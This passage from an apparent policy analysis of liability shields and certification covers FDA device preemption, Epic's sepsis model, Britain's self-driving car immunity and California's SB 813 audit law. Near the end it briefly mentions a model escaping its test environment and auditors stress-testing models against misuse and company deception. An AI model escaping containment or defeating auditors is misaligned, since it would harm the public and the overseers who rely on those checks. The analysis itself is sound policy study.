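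PIP had no liability shield, so the case is evidence about certification rather than immunity. But its bankruptcy left patients in much the same position as immunity would have, with the certifier as one of the few solvent companies they could sue. If a safe harbor relies on private certifiers, as proposals for AI verification bodies do, patients would need the certifier to be both liable and able to pay. In the United States, federal law generally protects the FDA from lawsuits over its decisions to approve devices, so patients usually cannot sue the agency instead.

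### AI devices and the De Novo route

The FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices by mid-2025, many of them for reading medical images. Well over 90% came through clearance and only a handful through premarket approval. *Riegel* therefore protects the makers of very few AI devices, while *Lohr* leaves the rest open to state-law claims.

The uncertain cases are devices authorized through De Novo classification, which is for low- or moderate-risk products that have no suitable predecessor. The FDA reviews the device, places it in Class I or II and, for Class II, sets "special controls" such as performance tests and warnings. Simon, Shachar and Cohen (2024), in *Innovating Preemption or Preempting Innovation?*, point out that the Supreme Court has never said how preemption applies to this group, which may include devices that use AI.

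| FDA route | What the FDA finds | Damages claims against the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | This device is reasonably safe and effective | Mostly preempted, except parallel claims |
| Clearance | The device is equivalent to an earlier one | Generally allowed |
| De Novo | General or special controls are enough for this new type of device | Unsettled |

In July 2024, a federal district court in Louisiana held in *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc* that federal law preempts claims challenging the safety and effectiveness of a De Novo device. The device was a skin patch that continuously measures a diabetic patient's glucose and warns of dangerous levels. Tauber (2024), a lawyer who writes for a blog on defending device manufacturers, welcomed the decision.

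The court let Dickson amend her claim that Dexcom had failed to warn her adequately. In a second ruling that September, it found this claim preempted too, on the facts she alleged. Tauber had objected to the first ruling because it implied that such a claim might survive if the manufacturer could have changed its warnings without the FDA's permission. Other courts do not have to follow either ruling, so a manufacturer cannot yet rely on De Novo classification to protect it from liability.

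If courts do follow *Dickson*, protection could spread well beyond De Novo devices. Once the FDA has created a new device type, competitors can get clearance by showing that their products are equivalent and meet the same special controls. In 2019 a state trial court in Utah had already held that special controls preempted design and manufacturing claims against a cleared device. On this reasoning, many makers of cleared AI devices could get protection similar to what approval provides, at much lower cost. In a survey cited by Rogers, companies' FDA-related costs averaged $24 million for a device that goes through clearance and $75 million for one that needs approval. Patients harmed by these cleared devices would have a stronger reason to sue the hospital.

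### Updates after approval

A developer may want to retrain an AI device every few months, so the version that harms a patient can differ from the one the FDA reviewed. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* studied approved conventional devices that manufacturers had changed through supplements. Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. The link may not be causal, since manufacturers probably make more changes to complex or troublesome devices. Software design caused about 11% of the recalls.

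Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then make any update within the plan without filing a supplement. This lets the manufacturer fix mistakes faster, but the arrangement fits awkwardly with *Riegel*, where approval preempted state claims because the manufacturer had to keep to a fixed design.

Suppose a plan allows a developer to retrain an approved heart monitor as long as it still detects 90% of dangerous rhythms in a standard set of test cases. One update detects 92% overall but only 70% in patients with pacemakers, and one of those patients dies. The family argues that the developer should have tested that group separately. If the plan counts as a federal requirement, their claim would probably fail because it would add to that requirement. If a court decides that preemption covers only designs the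 FDA has reviewed, the claim could go ahead. The second reading would give the developer a reason to test more than the plan requires.

### A sepsis model with no shield

Many hospitals can also adopt the same model even when it gives them no legal protection. Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, offered its customers a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, though Epic had not obtained FDA approval or clearance for it, so neither Epic nor the hospitals had federal protection from liability.

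*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At an alert setting within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It scored 0.63 on a standard measure of how well a model separates sick patients from others, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

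Michigan needed only its own patient records to discover this, so other large hospitals could have done the same before relying on the model. They may not have done so partly for convenience, since the model came with software they already used. The threat of lawsuits was probably also weak. A patient whose sepsis the model missed would have to learn that it had failed, and then prove that a better model would have led her doctors to treat her in time. Choosing a widely used tool is also fairly safe under malpractice law, which drew physicians toward common practice in Frakes's study.

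Hospitals without a shield were therefore more like the lender who expects to pay for only a small part of the harm than the lender under full liability. Immunity might have changed their behavior less than the earlier example suggests. It would also have made that behavior harder to correct, because hospitals would have had even less reason to act once the Michigan results appeared.

Those results led Epic to revise the model in 2022 and advise hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. In 2024 the FDA authorized a different company's AI sepsis test through the De Novo route, so a hospital can now choose a tool that the agency has reviewed. Under the reasoning in *Dickson*, that choice could leave a misdiagnosed patient with no claim against the developer.

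Local testing has become more common, but many hospitals still don't do it. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) used a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, mostly from the supplier of their health records system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to run these checks. Poor hospitals may therefore need outside help with testing more than they need protection from lawsuits.

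## Immunity for users of authorized self-driving cars in Britain

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* intentionally reduces users' vigilance, which was an unwanted side effect of liability protection in the earlier cases. Under the Act, a person in the driving seat will be able to stop watching the road while an approved feature drives the car, and will not face prosecution for how the car behaves. This immunity covers only criminal offenses and similar penalties. People injured by the car keep their right to compensation, unlike patients whose claims federal preemption blocks.

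### How a car and its user qualify

The transport secretary can authorize a car only if it passes a "self-driving test". To pass, the car must have a feature that can drive it safely and legally without anyone controlling the car or watching it in order to step in immediately. The test depends on place and conditions, so a car might pass for motorways in daylight but fail for city streets.

The government must set out the safety standard in a statement of principles that both Houses of Parliament approve. The principles must be designed to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. Each car also needs an authorized self-driving entity, such as its manufacturer or software developer, to ensure that it continues to pass the test. The entity must have a good reputation and sound finances.

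While the self-driving feature drives, the person who could take the controls is the "user-in-charge". This person is not guilty of any offense for how the car drives, even if it speeds, runs a red light or kills someone. Some cars will not need a user-in-charge. A licensed operator will oversee their journeys, and anyone inside will be a passenger.

Most of these rules come from *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that recommend changes to British law. The main limit on the immunity is the transition demand, a signal that the user must take over within a set period. When the period ends, the user has a driver's responsibilities again, even if they never touched the wheel. If the car then stops in a motorway lane, prosecutors can charge the user, unless the car did not meet the requirements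 for handling a missed handover.

The user also has some protection just after taking over. Suppose the car turns the wrong way into a one-way street and the user takes control. They are driving the wrong way from the first second, but they commit no offense if the car caused the problem and they then drive as well as one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver. The Law Commissions first proposed protecting the user only if such a driver could not have avoided the offense. They widened the rule after consultees objected that someone who has just looked up from another activity may react poorly.

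Users keep their other duties throughout. They must be sober and licensed, insure the car, pay tolls, fasten children's seatbelts, report accidents and take responsibility for where they leave the car parked. Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a new offense of setting off in an obviously dangerous car, such as one with a loose load, which carries up to life imprisonment if it causes a death. Users also lose the immunity if they tamper with the car to make the feature work outside its authorized conditions. The Law Commissions gave the hypothetical example of someone warming a temperature sensor with a hairdryer so that a system designed not to run in freezing weather would run anyway.

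In court, the user must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no transition period had expired. The immunity therefore works like an affirmative defense, and the user will probably need the car's records to prove it.

### What happens after one crash

Suppose an authorized car on a motorway fails to recognize a stationary van and hits it, injuring the van's driver. The user was answering email on the car's built-in screen, and the car had not issued a transition demand.

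The police may begin with the car's owner, as they would after any crash. Once the records show that the feature was driving, the user has a defense to any charge over how the car was driven. The Law Commissions expected the police to refer such cases to a regulator.

The van's driver claims compensation from the car's insurer under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. She must show that the car caused her injury while driving itself, but not that anyone was at fault. Without this rule, she would have to sue a user who had done nothing wrong, or prove that complex software was defective.

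The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The manufacturer's share of the damages depends on how often insurers succeed. If the damages are £300,000 and insurers win one such claim in three, the manufacturer pays £100,000 on average and insurers pay the other £200,000, which they will probably pass on to car owners through premiums. The Law Commissions identified problems with how British product liability law treats software, but did not think Parliament had to solve them before the first self-driving cars arrived.

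Insurance premiums could still give owners some reason to buy safer cars, because an insurer sees claims from many cars of each model and can charge more for models that crash often. Users, like pilots of small planes, also risk being hurt in a crash.

The regulator can require the authorized entity to fix the fault, compensate road users or pay a penalty. It can act whenever the car does something that would be an offense if a human were driving, without having to prove that the entity was careless. The Law Commissions did not want these penalties to be automatic, because they thought the regulator should first find out why the car failed. The Act punishes dishonesty more severely, with up to five years in prison for an individual guilty of withholding safety information from the government or giving it false information. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed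 a heightened risk of the kind of incident that later killed or seriously injured someone.

### Why the law lets users stop watching

The Law Commissions mainly argued that if the law allows people not to pay attention, it cannot fairly punish them for failing to notice something. They also doubted that people could supervise a nearly self-driving car well even if the law required it.

A 2018 consultation paper by the Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart reviewed research on how people monitor machines. People find it harder to monitor a task passively than to do it themselves, and they become drowsy or distracted when they have little to do. Monitoring is harder still when they don't know what to look for, though training can help somewhat. After a machine has worked for a while without incident, people rely on it even when told that this is unsafe. If it gives too many false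 alarms, they may stop using it.

Airline pilots also tend to rely too much on automation despite their training, and ordinary drivers may do worse. In one English case, a driver moved into the passenger seat while his car's assistance system drove it along a motorway at 40 miles per hour. This research is good evidence that supervision gets worse as automation improves, but much of it comes from aviation and from cars that only assist the driver, so it can't show how many crashes a supervising driver would prevent in an authorized car.

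An example with invented numbers shows why the problem is hard to avoid. Suppose a car meets 100 serious hazards per million miles. An early system handles 90 and leaves ten to a supervising driver, who is busy enough to stay alert and catches eight, so two crashes result. A later system handles 98, but its driver has become inattentive and catches only 20% of the remaining two, so there are 1.6 crashes on average. The later system makes 80% fewer mistakes, but crashes fall by only 20%.

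Releasing this driver without improving the car would raise the number of crashes from 1.6 to two. But a system that handled 99 hazards with nobody watching would have only one crash. The safety benefit therefore comes from the authorization test, which requires the car to be safe without supervision. The immunity contributes indirectly by letting manufacturers sell cars that free up the driver's time, but only if those cars pass the test. The Law Commissions wanted manufacturers to have this commercial reason to build cars that don't need a supervisor.

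This also explains why the law does not make immunity conditional on monitoring, a condition that worked well for the lender with models S and A. The lender's checks were cheap and caught most failures, but drivers required to keep watching might catch few, and the manufacturer could blame them for the rest.

### Objections to the handover

Most consultees supported the immunity, but some wanted it to apply only if the user had switched on the feature in suitable conditions. France has a similar rule, which protects drivers who follow the system's terms of use. The Law Commissions feared that manufacturers would write ever longer terms to avoid responsibility. A ban on use in heavy rain, for example, would leave the user to decide whether the rain was heavy. The Commissions preferred a feature that cannot be switched on outside its limits.

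The Law Commissions also rejected rules that expect an inattentive user to notice problems without a transition demand. German law requires a driver to take over when "obvious circumstances" show that the system can no longer cope, and French law requires the driver to respond to emergency vehicles. A user who is reading may not notice either. The Law Commissions worried that a list of such events would be based on what the car could not do rather than on what a distracted person could do.

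The transition demand drew stronger objections. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping sets a minimum of ten seconds for the handover. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels more than 300 meters in that time. Some consultees doubted that anyone could safely take over a moving car without a much longer warning, especially as drivers lose practice. A government-commissioned review found no single accepted handover time, and the Law Commissions left the length to be decided in the authorization process. For the early years, they recommended banning users from sleeping or using handheld phones. They would allow built-in screens that switch off when a transition demand begins.

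A substantial minority of consultees wanted every car to be able to leave the traffic lane if the user failed to respond. The Law Commissions thought this would demand more than human drivers can always manage, since some motorways have no hard shoulder, and could delay the technology for too long. They expected, at minimum, a controlled stop in the lane with hazard lights flashing. This is probably the weakest part of the scheme, because it still relies on a passive person when the car cannot continue. Holding users criminally responsible may encourage them to stay awake, but it won't help them regain awareness of the traffic any faster.

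### When one fault reaches every car

Unlike one driver's bad habit, a software fault can affect every car of the same model. Suppose 200,000 cars install an update that sometimes misreads temporary lane markings. Each day 4,000 of them pass roadworks and 1% make a dangerous mistake, which adds up to 40 mistakes a day, or 200 if the fault lasts five days. Supervising drivers who caught 20% of these would have prevented 40, but under the British scheme users are not expected to prevent any.

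If all 200 mistakes cause crashes that cost £100,000 each, the total is £20 million. A manufacturer with only £5 million could not pay that, but because the insurers pay first, they bear the £15 million shortfall instead of the victims. This protects victims from a developer's insolvency better than a right to sue the developer alone, although insurers that cover many cars with the same software would face many losses at once.

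The pattern may also be hard to notice. Great Britain has 44 territorial police forces, so each would see about one of these incidents a day, and any one could look like an ordinary crash. The Act therefore requires the government to set up arrangements for identifying and investigating incidents, and lets it require reports from police and local authorities. The government must also publish a yearly assessment of how authorized cars perform. The Law Commissions did not expect companies to report many traffic violations themselves at first, because a car usually does what it was programmed to do and may be unable to detect that the program is wrong.

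Once the regulator suspects a fault, it can suspend the authorization while it investigates. It can also change the authorization to exclude certain places, such as roadworks, or withdraw it permanently. These steps can take effect as soon as the company receives notice. They change the car's legal status but not its software, so the government must also make rules to make it less likely that people unknowingly use a suspended feature. Users who could not reasonably have known about the suspension keep their immunity. The regulator can order the company to act to get the cars repaired, and Britain's vehicle agencies already arrange recalls with manufacturers.

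The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate the causes of crashes without assigning blame, much as air and rail accident investigators do. They can demand evidence and search premises, and their findings could help other companies whose software might have the same weakness.

These powers are broad, but a regulator may hesitate to use them if a large share of traffic depends on one system. Private users could go back to driving, though they might be out of practice. A city that relied on driverless taxis that all ran the same software could lose much of its transport overnight.

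### Where the scheme stands in late 2026

The immunity has not yet protected anyone, because the government has not begun to authorize cars. The law firm CMS reports in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* that full implementation of the Act is expected in the second half of 2027. According to SHMA's *UK government’s call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation* (2026), nearly all of the Act depends on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under it. The government asked 125 questions about those rules in a consultation that ended in March.

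In June it published ten draft safety principles, explained in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), and took comments until September 9. The draft uses a careful and competent driver as the standard. Some earlier respondents called this too low. The department argues that it is already higher than the standard of the average driver, who may be distracted or drunk, and that a stricter standard would be hard to measure and would delay the benefits of self-driving cars.

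The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, which found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. This is good evidence that one company's cars can outperform average drivers. The research did not test handovers to a user-in-charge, since nobody sat behind the wheel. The draft principles do not cover handovers either, and the department plans to address them elsewhere in the rules.

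Other parts of the scheme are further along. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reports that in July the government laid regulations before Parliament to restrict marketing terms for automated vehicles. The restrictions could help drivers who might otherwise mistake a car with driver assistance for a self-driving one, because they have no immunity if they stop watching the road.

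Permits for automated passenger services have been legally available since May 15, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. Government agencies have also adapted the framework used by driving examiners to assess vehicles for commercial pilots. These pilots should show how well the software handles British roads. But passengers in a driverless taxi never have to take the wheel, so such services will provide little evidence on whether someone who has been reading for half an hour can safely take over a moving car.

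## California's SB 813 and certification of AI models

Britain's law protects the user of an approved car and leaves its developer answerable to a regulator. The best-known American plan for certifying advanced AI originally protected developers instead, when other people misused their models. California's SB 813 grew out of that plan and at first offered much stronger protection than the plan did, but it offered almost none by the time it became law in September 2026.

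### Ball's proposal

Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that government license private bodies to certify the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A company that chooses to join must meet the body's safety standards and undergo yearly audits. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models cannot sue the company for damages. If a fraudster uses a certified company's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim can sue the fraudster but not the company.

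Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which do not have to compensate the victims of telephone fraud. But he does not think the police can deal with misuse alone. If AI agents could commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police would have to investigate each one while the developer had little obligation to prevent the next. He wants developers to do more to prevent misuse in advance, and the legal protection is meant to persuade them to do so.

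He prefers private bodies to a government agency partly because many groups would lobby the agency. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies all have reasons to slow a technology that competes with them. Agencies also tend to adopt new technology late, and Congress may not fund them properly. Several private bodies could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

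The proposed protection does not cover a developer's own use of its model, so a company would still be liable if a model escaped from its test environment and defrauded third parties. A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose the protection. Claims under civil rights and consumer protection laws would still be allowed, and the plan excludes physical products such as cars and robots. It also does not protect deployers. A bank that carelessly used a certified model would still be liable, much like a hospital using an FDA-approved device, and might have no developer to share the damages.

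### How the protection shrank

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep client records. In March, its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan to certify AI. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the bill's versions and the committee analyses, which show how the legal protection changed.

| Version | Effect in a lawsuit | Who could rely on it |
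|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is an affirmative defense, except against claims of intentional misconduct | Any defendant, including a deployer |
| May 2025 | Certification creates a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Developers only |
| January 2026 | No stated effect | Nobody |
| Law of September 2026 | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case | Either side, in a case about developing, modifying or using AI |

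Under the March 2025 version, the state attorney general would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time. A developer or deployer sued over injury or property damage caused by a model would have had a complete defense if the model was certified when the harm occurred. Ball's plan covered misuse by customers and excluded gross negligence, while the bill also covered the defendant's own negligence.

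Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee illustrated the effect with a company that buys certified self-driving software for its fleet. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on public roads anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. The staff also pointed out that deployers would have had a reason not to examine a certified model, because evidence that they knew of its dangers might help a plaintiff prove intentional misconduct. Full immunity gave the mortgage lender in the earlier example no reason to monitor model S, but this defense could have given it a reason to avoid monitoring even if monitoring were free.

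The committee approved the bill in April 2025 after McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a presumption. The presumption protected only developers, and a plaintiff could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Since plaintiffs have to prove carelessness anyway, the presumption would probably have changed few outcomes. In May, another committee kept the bill from advancing.

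McNerney removed the presumption on January 5, 2026. The new version renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs) and had a new state commission designate them (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). The Senate passed this version 31 to 7.

In July, McNerney agreed to add a sentence on how courts should treat audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Lawmakers later dropped the commission, which Assembly staff had expected to cost tens of millions of dollars. The Assembly passed the final version 67 to 6, the Senate agreed 37 to 0, and the governor signed it on September 9.

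### The law as signed

The final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish, by January 1, 2028, criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO must have enough technical expertise and must be independent of the companies it assesses. It can accept payment from them at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. It must report each year on its methods and on any changes to its funding that affect its independence.

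No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The agency must state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. Failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself make a company liable.

Section 8898.4(b) contains what remains of the original legal protection. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. That makes it admissible evidence, which is the weakest form of protection. Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, had argued in 2025 that courts could already weigh compliance with good standards, so the final rule is close to what it preferred.

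The section applies to developing, modifying or using a model, so a mortgage lender could cite an audit of the credit-scoring model it bought. The 2025 versions applied only to personal injury and property damage, so they probably would not have affected the rejected applicant, whose loss was financial. The signed law refers simply to harm. It also does not limit the evidence to defendants. If an audit warned that the model mixed up people's records and the lender ignored the warning, the audit should help the applicant.

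Even evidence of this kind could influence a lender's choice of model. In the earlier example of models S and A, suppose applicants harmed by either model have a 90% chance of recovering their losses. With monitoring, S costs the lender an average of $19,000 a year and A costs $17,500, so the lender buys A. Now suppose an audit of S lowers that chance to 70% for applicants harmed by S. S with monitoring then costs $17,000, so the lender switches to it. The lender still has a strong reason to monitor, since S without monitoring would cost $28,000.

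A's developer could respond by getting its own audit. If that also lowered the applicants' chance to 70%, monitored A would cost $16,500 and win the customer back, unless the audit added more than $500 to its price. A developer with few customers may struggle to keep the increase within $500 because it spreads the audit's cost over fewer sales. The main risk under the signed law is therefore that audits favor large vendors. The risk that deployers will stop checking is much smaller than under the first version.

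SB 813 does not make clear which standards count. It sets up working groups to help identify them, but most of its detailed instructions concern who can be an IVO, not what an audit must test. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that the undefined standards would create uncertainty in court and that companies could end up being expected to buy the voluntary audits. The section only addresses audits that have taken place, but under the reasoning of *The T.J. Hooper*, a company that skipped an audit might still have to explain why once its competitors were getting them.

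### Who wanted the shield

Groups concerned with injured people were the first to oppose the shield. Consumer Attorneys of California argued that people harmed should not lose their claims if a certifier's standards turned out to be inadequate. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity made a similar argument using the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. The developer would have kept its defense as long as it had not intended the crash, possibly even while the attorney general was removing the certifier's designation and the certifier was preparing to withdraw its approval.

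This argument is strong against the first version of SB 813, which excused ordinary and even gross negligence. It is weaker against Ball's plan, which would not protect a grossly negligent developer, and weaker still against the May 2025 presumption.

Associations representing companies that the shield would have protected also opposed the bill. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted California to rely on established standards bodies and worried that the certifiers would give industry too little voice. The California Chamber of Commerce asked what "heightened care" and "significant harm" meant, and doubted that the attorney general's office had the technical expertise to choose certifiers. Their members apparently did not value the defense enough to accept a new certification system in exchange. After the presumption was removed, TechNet complained that the bill lacked clear incentives.

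Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, sponsored the bill. Fathom argued that IVOs could update their standards as fast as the technology changed and would put experts in charge of them. It also expected verified companies to gain a market advantage, which would encourage others to improve. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought traditional agencies would struggle to keep up.

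Fathom also hoped to become a certifier, and told the committee that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify. This interest is a reason to question how well certification would work if the certifiers were the main beneficiaries, though it does not make Fathom's arguments wrong. The market advantage that Fathom describes does not depend on a liability shield, and by August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic supported the bill even though it offered no such shield. Anthropic's letter emphasized the value of outside experts who could test advanced models and not just a company's internal controls.

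The committee changed the defense to a presumption because of these objections. It is less certain why McNerney then gave up the presumption. Any one of three problems could have been enough: it offered developers little, it still attracted opposition, and it might have made lawsuits more complicated, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

### Verifiers that compete for clients

A developer that can choose its verifier has a reason to choose a lenient one, much as issuers of mortgage securities shopped for favorable ratings. Suppose a certificate with full legal protection is worth $10 million a year to a developer, and a strict verifier has a 30% chance of refusing to grant it, compared with 5% for a lenient one. The developer's expected loss is then $3 million with the strict verifier and $500,000 with the lenient one. The strict verifier would have to charge $2.5 million less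 to win the contract, even though its tests probably cost more to run.

California's ban on payments that depend on the result helps only a little. It prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a favorable report, but the developer can still hire a different certifier the following year.

If a certificate fully shields a developer from liability, every valid certificate protects the developer equally, however weak the testing behind it. If the certificate is only evidence, the injured person's lawyer can show the jury what the verifier failed to test, so a careful verifier's report helps the developer more. The signed law therefore gives verifiers a better reason to build a reputation for rigor than the first version did. This incentive works only if cases reach court and juries can tell a good audit from a bad one, which may be hard with such a technical subject.

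Ball argues that government could deter lenient verifiers by revoking their licenses, which would end the protection of every company they had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a careless verifier and to worry about the conduct of its other clients. Ball acknowledges that revocation would be very costly for a state. Because only a serious failure would provoke it, he expects verifiers to be especially careful about major harms.

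A government might hesitate to revoke the license of a verifier that had certified nearly all the leading developers, because doing so would expose them all to lawsuits at once, including those that had done nothing wrong. The largest verifier would then have the least reason to fear revocation, and developers could come to see it as the safest choice, whatever the quality of its work. Ball's plan would work better with several verifiers of similar size, but Fathom's estimate suggests that there might not be many qualified candidates.

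A small number of verifiers can also cause correlated failures among models that otherwise have little in common. If two verifiers assess models from ten developers using the same test for dangerous requests, and the test leaves out requests in some languages, all the models could pass with the same weakness. Licensing competing verifiers would help only if they tested for different things.

The March 2025 bill did little to prevent these problems. Certifiers would have audited their own independence and reported the findings to the attorney general. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one certifier and could not have changed an applicant's plan. The May version added rules on conflicts of interest. The signed law also requires procedures for suspending IVOs over conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor documentation, but the agency has not yet written them.

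### Certificates for models that change

Ball notes that developers adjust their models almost every week, sometimes without announcing it. Certificates would therefore go out of date even faster than medical device approvals. If each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw that the verifier would have caught, the chance of at least one such flaw after 50 unchecked updates is about 40%.

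This is why he would certify companies instead of individual models. A verifier would examine how a company tests updates, controls access and monitors misuse, so the approval could remain meaningful after the company changed its models. But a company certificate, like any condition based on process, provides less information about the particular model at issue in a lawsuit.

A May 2025 amendment to SB 813 made clear that certifiers would approve specific models and applications. Certifiers' plans had to state which updates required a new certificate. The protection depended on whether the model had a certificate at the time of the injury. If a certifier discovered a new flaw, withdrawing the certificate would have immediately weakened a paying client's legal position, while waiting would have kept the protection in place as more people got hurt.

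A deployer can also change a model by training it further on its own data. The January 2026 version required IVO applicants to explain how they would handle the risks this creates, but the signed law has no such detailed requirement. A court can still give an old audit less weight, or ask whether the auditor ever saw the modified model. Under a complete defense, a court could do this only if the statute said that the changes had ended the certificate.

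### Harms too large to pay for

Ball doubts that negligence suits would do much to prevent catastrophes. A disaster could bankrupt most AI companies, and he argues that companies tend to ignore risks they could not survive. He also worries that courts would get smaller cases wrong and seriously slow the development of AI for little benefit. He thinks insurance is not yet a solution because insurers lack the data to price the risk.

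The first point is sound for companies with limited assets. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion could spend $5 million a year on a safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster by one in 1,000. The safeguard would prevent $50 million in expected harm each year. But the developer could never pay more than $1 billion in damages, so the safeguard would reduce its expected liability by at most $1 million a year. Liability alone would not persuade the developer to buy it, and a verifier that required it could prevent far more harm than the safeguard costs.

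This supports checking models before they cause harm, but it is a weaker argument for a shield. The same ignorance that stops insurers from pricing the risk would make it hard for a verifier to know which safeguards are enough. The threat of damages can also work well for harms that a developer can pay for. Suppose an additional safeguard costs $5 million and eliminates a 5% yearly chance of $400 million in harm from misuse. If the developer is liable, the safeguard saves it an expected $20 million a year in damages. If the developer has a complete shield, the safeguard saves it nothing in damages, so whether the developer adds it depends on whether the verifier thinks to require it.

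Ball has suggested softer versions of his plan. In one, the full shield would apply only below some level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that level, the developer would get only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. This would help victims of a disaster recover whatever the developer could pay and restore much of the deterrence for the largest technology companies. But it would shield the $1 billion developer from liability for the $400 million harm, which liability does deter, while leaving it liable for the disaster, which liability does little to deter. A shield that covered only small claims would weaken deterrence less but would be worth less to developers.

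In the other version, a developer would become liable after the fact if the harm was bad enough for the verifier to revoke its certificate. This preserves more of the incentive to be careful, especially if the verifier can revoke the certificate because the developer hid test results or ignored a known danger. But if verifiers revoked certificates simply because the harm was large, developers could not predict when they would be protected from liability. The verifier would also, in effect, decide whether its own client had to pay damages, and ruling against the client might mean admitting its own mistake.

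### Requiring audits instead of rewarding them

Illinois took a more direct approach with SB 315, which became law in 2026 and requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire independent auditors every year. The auditors must have access to the materials they need. They report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any important departures from it and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

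The main reason to offer developers legal protection is to persuade them to accept outside scrutiny, and an audit mandate removes that reason. A mandate also covers companies that would not have volunteered, which may be the ones that most need an audit. Developers can still choose lenient auditors, however, because they select and pay their own.

California lawmakers had tried to require audits several times. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI transparency, for example, lost its audit requirement before it passed. Industry groups opposing a related bill argued that the AI auditing profession barely existed and had no settled standards for audits or auditors' conduct. SB 813 addresses this objection by starting to define who is qualified to audit, and a later mandate could build on that definition.

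Other states have chosen different combinations. Ohio's House Bill 628 proposes IVOs together with a rebuttable presumption, the kind of protection that California considered and dropped. In 2026, TechNet cited the Ohio bill and a pilot program in Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, and warned that companies could face conflicting best practices. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a federal discussion draft in June 2026 under which a national center would license IVOs. Large frontier developers would have to retain an IVO to check their compliance and assess whether their safeguards were adequate.

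Because of these differences, the same audit report could protect a company more in Ohio than in California if Ohio enacts its bill. An injured Californian's lawyer could argue that the audit deserves little weight, while an injured Ohioan might first have to overcome a presumption in the company's favor based on the same report. Developers would then have a reason to design their audits around the requirements of the state that offers the most protection.

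### What an auditor can establish today

Supporters and opponents of SB 813 agreed that AI safety testing is an immature field. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the bill, wrote that advanced AI had no consistent requirements for safety testing and no reliable standards for deciding who could do it. The bill's opponents said much the same about auditors.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, describes four levels of assurance. The lowest involves audits of limited duration, and the highest would require continuous checks that work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The upper two are not yet feasible, so a certificate that gave complete immunity would rest on audits that a dishonest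 company might be able to fool, as PIP fooled its certifier by hiding silicone.

At the lower levels, an auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests it described, reported bad results as well as good ones, and restricted access to its most dangerous models. It can also repeat some of the tests. These checks would help a court decide whether the developer took reasonable care.

Showing that a model is safe against deliberate misuse is much harder. Suppose an auditor makes 3,000 attempts to get a model to help with fraud and every attempt fails. If real attempts resemble the auditor's, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 will succeed. But with ten million attempts a day, a rate just below that would still allow nearly 10,000 successful frauds, the number in Ball's example. Criminals also share methods that work and drop those that fail, so their attempts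 may soon look different from the auditor's. To rule out more than ten successes a day with the same confidence, an auditor would need about three million failed attempts and would have to keep inventing new methods.

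## The RISE Act and the federal dispute over immunity for AI developers

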